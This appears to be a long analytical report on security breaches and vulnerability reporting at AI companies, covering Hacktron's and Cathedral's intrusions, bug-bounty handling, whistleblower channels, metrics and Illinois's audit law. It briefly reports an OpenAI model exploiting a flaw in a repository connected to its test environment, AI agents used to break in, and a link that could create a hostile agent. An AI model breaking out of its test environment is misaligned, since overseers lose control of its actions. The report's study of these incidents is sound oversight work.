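The break-in was part of a wider project that tested the same kind of weakness at several companies. Hacktron said the project took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage fees, which a criminal group could easily afford. It also said it knew of no company except Shopify that had detected the activity, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. Hacktron couldn't see the companies' internal alerts, so others may have noticed without telling it.

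In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug to OpenAI. On a device an attacker had already compromised, the bug exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history and let the attacker interact invisibly with the user's browser sessions. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See told the New York Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's bounty program and reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the bug, mentioned it in its release notes without giving details, and paid $500.

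Wardle thought $500 was low for such a severe flaw. OpenAI could argue that the flaw deserved a lower rating because someone who controls a victim's device can already do a great deal of damage. That might explain the size of the award, but not the delay. A researcher without friends at OpenAI could have reported the same bug equally well and waited much longer.

The New York Times wrote that outside researchers said OpenAI had initially disregarded their findings. That description fits Objective-See's experience, but not a flaw that OpenAI fixed in 14 hours. Hacktron complained of hostility, which can also do harm because researchers who expect an angry reply may report their next finding elsewhere or not at all.

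### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through weaknesses in business software made by other companies. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a defunct US cost-cutting agency, founded the startup. It reported its findings to Anthropic through the bounty program in early October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, and told the makers of the affected software. The Washington Post published the story on October 26.

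Cathedral says its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' products. Both can be true, but quoting only the 12 hours as a measure of Anthropic's defenses leaves out the days of failed attempts.

The two companies largely agree about the kinds of data involved.

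| Cathedral reached | Cathedral didn't reach, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Source code |
| Salary data and job offers | Model weights |
| Slack messages, some about advanced models | Customers' messages to Claude |
| Contact details for some customers and partners | Claude's replies to customers |
| Basic user account records | |

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the problems, and that it informed federal officials. The response seems good, although a maker's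 assurance is weaker evidence than a retest by someone else. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another security company, made much the same point to TechRadar.

Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the break-in's consequences for national security and broke the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says that it minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice.

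Anthropic has a good argument about national security, since a spy would have needed the code or the weights to copy Claude. But messages about advanced models can reveal what a company is working on and which methods have failed, and a rival government would value both. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said the whole industry struggles with outside applications that connect to internal systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

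The accusation that Cathedral broke the rules is harder to judge. Salary data seems more than a researcher needs to prove an intrusion, but Cathedral may have opened only a few records to find out what it had reached. Anthropic could support its case, without revealing any of the data, by publishing a list of the systems and times that Cathedral left out of its report. Until someone compares the two companies' logs, outsiders have no good basis for choosing between their accounts.

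In April 2026, Anthropic had already said it was investigating a report that people had gained unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a supplier's environment. Members of a private online forum had reportedly used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic had no indication that the activity extended beyond the supplier. The report involved stolen or misused credentials rather than flawed business software, but in both cases Anthropic depended on another company's security.

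### What Jacob Coxon said about security

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, about seven weeks before the Cathedral story. Some coverage connects the two. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* says that a developer resigned in September because Anthropic was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. If that were right, Coxon would have warned about the same kind of system that Cathedral later entered.

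In the first of his posts, which paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward AI that can improve itself. Later in the thread, he wrote that nobody should start the final stage of the AI race from a private company's Slack, according to translations in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He was objecting to a few people at a company making such a decision for everyone. His posts don't criticize Slack's security, and he would presumably have objected just as much if it were perfect.

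Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that compromises on safety are inevitable when companies compete, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Greek and Russian use one word for both safety and security, so his remark is easy to misread in translation as being about security. The rest of the interview is about AI systems that escape human control. He also said he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere.

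Other evidence makes Coxon more credible, but it doesn't show that he witnessed a security flaw. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he gave up money to resign. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Both facts support the view that Coxon's fears about AI were sincere and that some colleagues shared them, but neither concerns Anthropic's business software.

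### The cases compared

| Case | Who told whom | Evidence beyond the reporter's word | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of Chinese infiltration, 2023 | Aschenbrenner told board members | An intrusion into Slack, but no known link to China | OpenAI disputes many of his claims and says the memo didn't cause his dismissal |
| Broad access to code | Employees told OpenAI's leaders and board | Hacktron reached a repository through an employee's account | OpenAI says much of its most sensitive work is stored separately |
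| Unreviewed test tools | Three people told Reuters | Agents exploited a flaw in software connected to the test environment | OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly |
| Weak monitoring of tests | Two employees emailed executives | OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack | Executives put the release schedule first, according to the emails |
| Forum and login flaws, July 2026 | Hacktron told OpenAI | OpenAI's fix and payment | Criticism, a fix in about 14 hours, an apology and $6,500 |
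| Exposed chat histories, September 2026 | Objective-See told OpenAI | OpenAI's fix and release notes | A delay until personal contacts helped, then a fix and $500 |
| Flaws in business software, October 2026 | Cathedral told Anthropic | Anthropic confirmed limited access | Access cut off the same day, with a dispute over severity and conduct |
| Race to build self-improving AI, September 2026 | Coxon told the public | Agreement from a senior colleague | Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed |

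### Where insiders and outsiders described the same weakness

The warnings and outside reports overlap most clearly on OpenAI's code. Hacktron's break-in supports the employees' warning about intruders, but it is weaker evidence that too many employees had access.

To see why, suppose Hacktron had taken over five employees' accounts at random. If 90% of employees could open the repository, at least one of the five would almost certainly have had access. If only 10% could, the chance would still be about 41%, so the break-in would be only about 2.4 times as likely at 90% access as at 10%. The true difference may be smaller, because people who connect a coding tool to the company's code are probably engineers who need that code.

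In May 2026, malicious software infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers got into some of the internal repositories that the employees could open. OpenAI said the attackers took a limited amount of login information and no other code or data, according to The Hacker News. The case shows how staff permissions determine what an intruder can reach. But the attackers reached only a "limited subset" of repositories, which also fits OpenAI's claim that it stores some of its work separately.

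The link between the unreviewed test tools and the Hugging Face attack is more tentative. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on May 26, an OpenAI model found and exploited a vulnerability in a file repository connected to the test environment. Employees had said that nobody consistently checked changes to the test tools, but the repository was another company's product, so a review of OpenAI's own changes could easily have missed the vulnerability. Such a review might still have led someone to ask why the test environment was connected to the repository at all.

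Complaints about OpenAI's use of Slack come up repeatedly. The hacker read employees' messages there in 2023, and employees worried about research documents on it. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron said his team's access could have let him read all of the company's Slack messages, and he asked why OpenAI was using Slack for "nuclear Manhattan projects". The shared concern is how much sensitive material OpenAI put on a service that so many people could use. These complaints don't show that Slack itself is badly made.

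No comparable overlap is publicly known at Anthropic. An employee may have given a private warning that matches Cathedral's findings. Coxon's resignation does not match them, because he was writing about a different danger.

### Interests, anonymous sources and missing cases

The unnamed sources have good reasons to stay unnamed, but their anonymity makes them hard to count. Reuters relied mainly on five people and the New York Times on at least two employees. Some may be the same people, or may have heard about the same incident from one colleague, so they should not be counted as seven independent witnesses. The emails the Times saw are better evidence than anyone's memory. They show that employees raised the subject before the attack, although the newspaper published only parts of the exchange.

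Many of the people and organizations involved also had something to gain. Hacktron sells security services, and a break-in at OpenAI is good advertising. Cathedral has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. It therefore benefits if officials worry about attacks by AI. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The administration had a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, so the official wasn't neutral either.

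The AI companies have at least as strong a motive to play down their problems. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* notes that the Cathedral story appeared hours after Anthropic filed for its initial public offering. OpenAI is planning one as well. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, disclosed the lawsuit in its story. These interests are good reasons to discount words such as "serious" and "limited", but not facts that both sides accept, such as Hacktron's access to employee accounts.

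The largest bias is probably in which cases become news. An employee whose manager fixes a problem has little reason to call a journalist. Outside reports that go smoothly sometimes appear in the technical press, but they attract less attention. For instance, the security company Zenity found that a single link could create a hostile AI agent inside a customer's organization. OpenAI had dealt with it by June 8, 2026, more than six weeks before The Hacker News covered it, and there was no public quarrel. OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded reports of hundreds of vulnerabilities, so two unhappy researchers can't show how the company treats most reports.

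Some badly handled cases are missing too. A researcher under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to complain, and one who gives up after an automated rejection may not bother. Employees with valuable equity may stay quiet. Coxon was one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over concerns about AI safety, while OpenAI has had several such departures. Anthropic may have fewer security problems, its staff may be more loyal, or reporters may have looked harder at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. News stories alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

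## Who oversees the process and how its results are measured

The executives who answered the two OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring also had to release the models on time. They may have considered the warning fairly, but they had a strong reason to let the tests continue. Many security reports involve a similar conflict of interest, because the people who know a system well enough to judge a report about it often built the system or were responsible for protecting it.

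### Engineers and lawyers with a stake in the answer

The engineer who designed a login system can probably test a report of a flaw in it faster than anyone else. But if the report is right, the engineer made a mistake and may have to postpone other work to fix it. Even an honest engineer who is sure the design is sound may give up after one or two failed attempts to reproduce the flaw.

Bounty staff have a milder conflict of interest, since high ratings cost the company money. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one OpenAI team triages both of its public bounty programs. The two programs pay very different rewards, so the team can affect how much a report earns by moving it from one to the other.

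The conflict is worse when company lawyers run the whistleblower channel, because their professional duty is to the company. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns that these lawyers don't have to pass complaints on to the government. A lawyer could follow the profession's rules and still advise managers to write down as little as possible about a security lapse, in case someone sues.

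Lawyers' involvement can also hide the records that do exist. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential, and AIWI notes that OpenAI's 2026 policy doesn't rule out claiming it over discussions of a report. An employee who sued for retaliation might then be unable to see how the company had handled their complaint. The company still needs advice on which laws require it to notify a regulator, and by when, but lawyers can give that advice without deciding what to investigate or when to close the case.

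### What each remedy can compel

| Remedy | What it can compel | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|
| Separate case owner | Replies and written reasons from the teams involved, if executives back the owner | A repair that executives refuse to fund |
| Appeal outside the product team | A second test, and a new rating or reward | Any change to a report that nobody appeals |
| Regular reports to the board | Answers, records and repairs from management | Questions about problems that managers left out |
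| Outside ombudsperson | Usually nothing beyond what the company has agreed to | Documents, repairs or discipline |
| Independent auditor | Access to the records that a law or contract specifies | Repairs, unless the law or contract provides for them |

A case owner is one person outside the product team who is responsible for a report until it closes. Assigning one takes few resources and could prevent delays like the one Patrick Wardle got around by contacting people he knew at OpenAI. The owner must be able to ask why nobody has replied to a report for two weeks, but doesn't need exceptional engineering skill.

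An appeal is worthwhile only if the reviewer looks at the original evidence and, if necessary, repeats the attack. A reviewer who only reads the product team's explanation will probably agree with it. The reviewer also shouldn't report to the manager whose decision is under appeal.

The board has the most power over a company, but directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. A summary showing that 94% of reports were closed on time could omit the only report that matters. Directors would learn more from a list of the oldest serious reports still open, with the name of the executive who accepted each delay. They should also meet the head of compliance without other executives in the room.

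An ombudsperson hears concerns confidentially and helps people resolve them. An employee who doesn't trust the compliance team might talk to one, particularly about a complaint against senior leaders. AIWI found no separate path for such complaints in OpenAI's policy. But if managers ignore the ombudsperson's advice, the employee still has to decide whether to go to the board or a regulator.

Auditors can find patterns that employees no longer notice, but an annual audit is too slow for a flaw that someone can exploit today. A company that can afford only two of these remedies should choose case owners and appeals, because they can change how a report is handled while the flaw still exists.

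### A shared register of reports

A company may keep bounty reports on an outside platform, employee complaints in a compliance system and incidents in the security team's records. The staff who run each system can then reasonably dismiss a problem as minor because they don't know what is in the other systems.

A shared register would link these records by the affected control, meaning the safeguard that failed or was missing. In this invented example, every entry concerns the control that limits access to code:

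| Month | Source | What happened | Rating on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Employee | Contractors keep access after their projects end | Low |
| February | Bounty | A login token still works after the user signs out | Low |
| April | Incident | A stolen login reached two repositories that its owner didn't need | Medium |
| May | Bounty | An error page displays the names of internal repositories | Low |
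| June | Employee | A review of old accounts is four months late | Low |

Together, these entries describe a plausible theft. An attacker could learn the repositories' names from the error page, steal a former contractor's token and use it long after the contractor signed out. The late review makes it less likely that anyone would notice the old account.

The company could require an outside review whenever a control receives a certain number of entries in six months, but the number should be high enough that chance alone rarely triggers a review. Suppose the register receives 120 unrelated entries a year, spread randomly over 40 controls. Each control would average 1.5 entries in six months, and about 19% of the controls, or roughly eight, would reach three by chance. Fewer than 2% would reach five, so five is a much better trigger. The company should also give entries more weight when they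 come from different kinds of sources. Two bounty hunters may have run the same scanner, but an employee and an outsider who describe the same weakness probably found it separately.

Most users of the register need a case number, the control, an approximate date, the severity and the status, but they don't need to know who sent the report. The original complaint can stay in the compliance system, where only the investigator can open it, and the company should record every attempt to access it.

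Even without a name, the June entry could identify the person who had been asking for the review, so compliance staff might write "account reviews overdue" and give only the quarter. If even that would expose someone, they could wait to add the entry until auditors have asked several teams about the same control. The register should also leave out working exploits, in case an attacker gets into it.

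### Six measures and how to game them

| Measure | How to game it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first human reply | Send a stock message by hand | Time to a decision with reasons |
| Time to fix, by severity | Lower the ratings or leave difficult cases open | Downgrades and the age of open cases |
| Share of fixes that fail a retest | Repeat only the original attack | The number of variants and who wrote them |
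| Share of closed reports reversed on appeal | Make appeals difficult | The number of appeals and a check of random closures |
| Repeat findings | Record each one under a different control | An outsider's classification of a sample |
| Retaliation complaints | Discourage people from complaining | Anonymous staff surveys and what later happened to reporters |

Replying quickly is an easy standard to meet. At the time of Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, HackerOne's standard was to respond to a report within five days and triage it within ten. Organizations met the standard in 97% of responses on average, although five met it less than 20% of the time. Measuring response times can therefore identify the worst programs, but it can't distinguish a thoughtful reply from a quick, wrong rejection.

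Measuring a company by its average time to fix can discourage repairs. Suppose a company receives ten critical reports, fixes eight of them in ten days each and leaves the other two open for 200 days. Its average is ten days, because open cases don't count. If it then fixes one of the two, its average rises to about 31 days, even though the company has become safer. Publishing the age of open cases would remove this incentive to leave them open.

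A high failure rate on retests may be a good sign if the testers wrote difficult variants of the original attack. Someone comparing two companies would need to know how hard each one tried to break its own fixes.

The share of decisions reversed on appeal depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all closed reports or only from those appealed. If a company closes 1,000 reports, receives 20 appeals and reverses ten decisions, it has reversed 1% of its closures but 50% of those appealed. The company would probably prefer to publish the 1%. The 50% is a better reason to check some of the 980 closures that nobody appealed, although a smaller share of those may be wrong, since researchers presumably appeal when they have a strong case.

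A low number of retaliation complaints is difficult to interpret because frightened employees won't complain. NAVEX Global (2018), which sells internal reporting systems, describes a similar problem with reports in general. Many leadership teams said their goal was to receive no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the system exists. Executives' bonuses shouldn't depend on a low number of reports or complaints.

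### What 409 rewarded vulnerabilities can't measure

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 138 a year. Using data from around the start of 2019, Walshe and Simpson calculated that an average program could expect 156 valid reports a year. OpenAI's lower figure does not show that it was more secure than an average company had been several years earlier.

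The number of bugs found depends on how many people looked and what attracted them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 programs on HackerOne, reports that the number of discovered bugs rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. Programs with higher bounties or better reputations received more bugs, older programs received fewer, and the launch of a new program drew researchers away from existing ones. A low count at OpenAI could therefore mean that its security is good or that researchers were busy with other programs.

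*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received about 37% more bugs a month after it raised its rewards in July 2024. Bug counts can therefore rise even when products have not become less secure.

OpenAI's total also combines minor and critical flaws and leaves out those its own staff found first. More useful measures would be the number of rewarded flaws that were critical, the number of active researchers and how long repairs took.

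The overlap between separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose outsiders find 50 flaws in a product, internal testers find 40, and 20 of the flaws are found by both. The outsiders found half of the internal testers' flaws, so they may have found about half of all the flaws, which would make 100 in total. Together they found 70, which leaves about 30. This estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

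### Evidence that bounties work

Walshe and Simpson collected public data on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs between December 2018 and January 2019. A HackerOne program cost $230 a day on average, or about $84,000 a year, and was expected to receive 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. They estimated the first-year cost of a London software engineer at $65,133, so an average program cost more than hiring one additional engineer but less than hiring two.

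A serious weakness of this comparison is that the cost figures seem to include only payments to researchers, not the staff who read, test and repair what the researchers find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives a sense of what this work could cost, using an AI-assisted search of Firefox that led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. If an expert took between half an hour and two hours to check each submission, validation would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. For 156 valid reports, that would be roughly $40,000 to $400,000 a year. At the upper end, the bounty would cost much more than two engineers, even without counting repairs.

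Walshe and Simpson also didn't know how many flaws the engineers would have found or prevented, and they acknowledge that this limits the comparison. Their study is decent evidence that bounties find real flaws at a moderate price, but it only weakly supports choosing a bounty over hiring engineers.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) analyzed HackerOne's private data using instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of one factor from others that change with it. Their results support the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. The data are richer than any public dataset, but outsiders can't easily check them, and Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty services.

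Google's 2024 reward increase provides better evidence about pay. Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared bugs reported from January 2023 to December 2024, including 957 in the programs with higher rewards and 367 in two programs whose rewards did not change.

The study tested for a sudden jump at the date of the increase, in case reports had already been rising. For all bugs, the estimated jump was about 10 a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the increase may have had no effect on the total. The evidence was stronger for bugs in the most important systems, which rose by three a month. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The comparison programs showed no significant changes.

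Higher pay attracted a small group of very productive new researchers and led existing researchers to find more of the valuable bugs, but it didn't increase the number of new researchers. This suggests that a company gets more from raising its top rewards than from raising all rewards slightly.

The study covers only six months after the change, most of its authors worked at Google, and they don't rule out other causes. It also ends before AI tools greatly increased the number of reports. Most importantly, it counts reported bugs rather than break-ins, so a company could receive reports of three more serious bugs a month and still lose data to an attacker who exploited a different one.

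### Evidence on internal reporting

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from a provider of reporting systems. According to NAVEX Global, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of these systems was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement amounts over three years. A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average.

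In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that more reports may mean managers are trying to deal with problems before anyone sues, not necessarily that there are more problems. This is a good reason not to treat a rise in complaints at an AI company as proof that its security is getting worse.

The study doesn't show that installing a hotline prevents lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems more were also typically older and more profitable, according to NAVEX Global, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, and an AI company could settle every harassment complaint fairly while ignoring an engineer who warned about access to its code.

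No study seems to have tested whether bounties or internal reporting systems make AI developers more secure. Wang and colleagues studied Google, which develops AI, but did not separate AI flaws from others. The Abuse program, which covered Google's AI products at the time, was also one of the two whose rewards stayed the same. Piao and colleagues studied AI vendors, but they compared written policies rather than break-ins or repair times.

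OpenAI could help fill this gap by publishing monthly counts of valid reports at each severity level for the year before and the year after it raised its rewards in November 2026. Researchers would need to compare these with counts from a program whose rewards didn't change, because AI tools were increasing the number of reports almost everywhere. They would also have to allow for OpenAI's security sprint, which began at about the same time.

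### Do the new outside audits examine reports?

Illinois's AI safety law will require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal reporting process much like California's, and lets covered employees use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

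The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but may restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

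The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. They have a point, because the auditor needs experience in both formal auditing and the safety of advanced models.

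The law limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the company's published safety framework and related disclosures. Separate sections cover incident reports and covered employees' reports, so the law does not require a general audit of how companies handle reports. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might read an employee's complaint about access to the weights. A bounty report about leaked customer emails would probably fall outside the audit.

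The White House accord is broader in some ways but much weaker. It is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify one testing method.

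The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". None of the four commitments mentions bounty reports or whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore test whether an alarm works without asking how staff respond to it, which was the more important question before the Hugging Face attack.

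Companies could arrange a better audit under the existing Illinois law, which requires them to comply with their own frameworks and requires the auditor to check that they do. If a company's framework promised that someone outside the product team would review every rejected report about access to model weights, the auditor would have to look for evidence of those reviews. The auditor could read a random sample of closed cases and send test reports through the bounty form and the employee hotline to see who answers.
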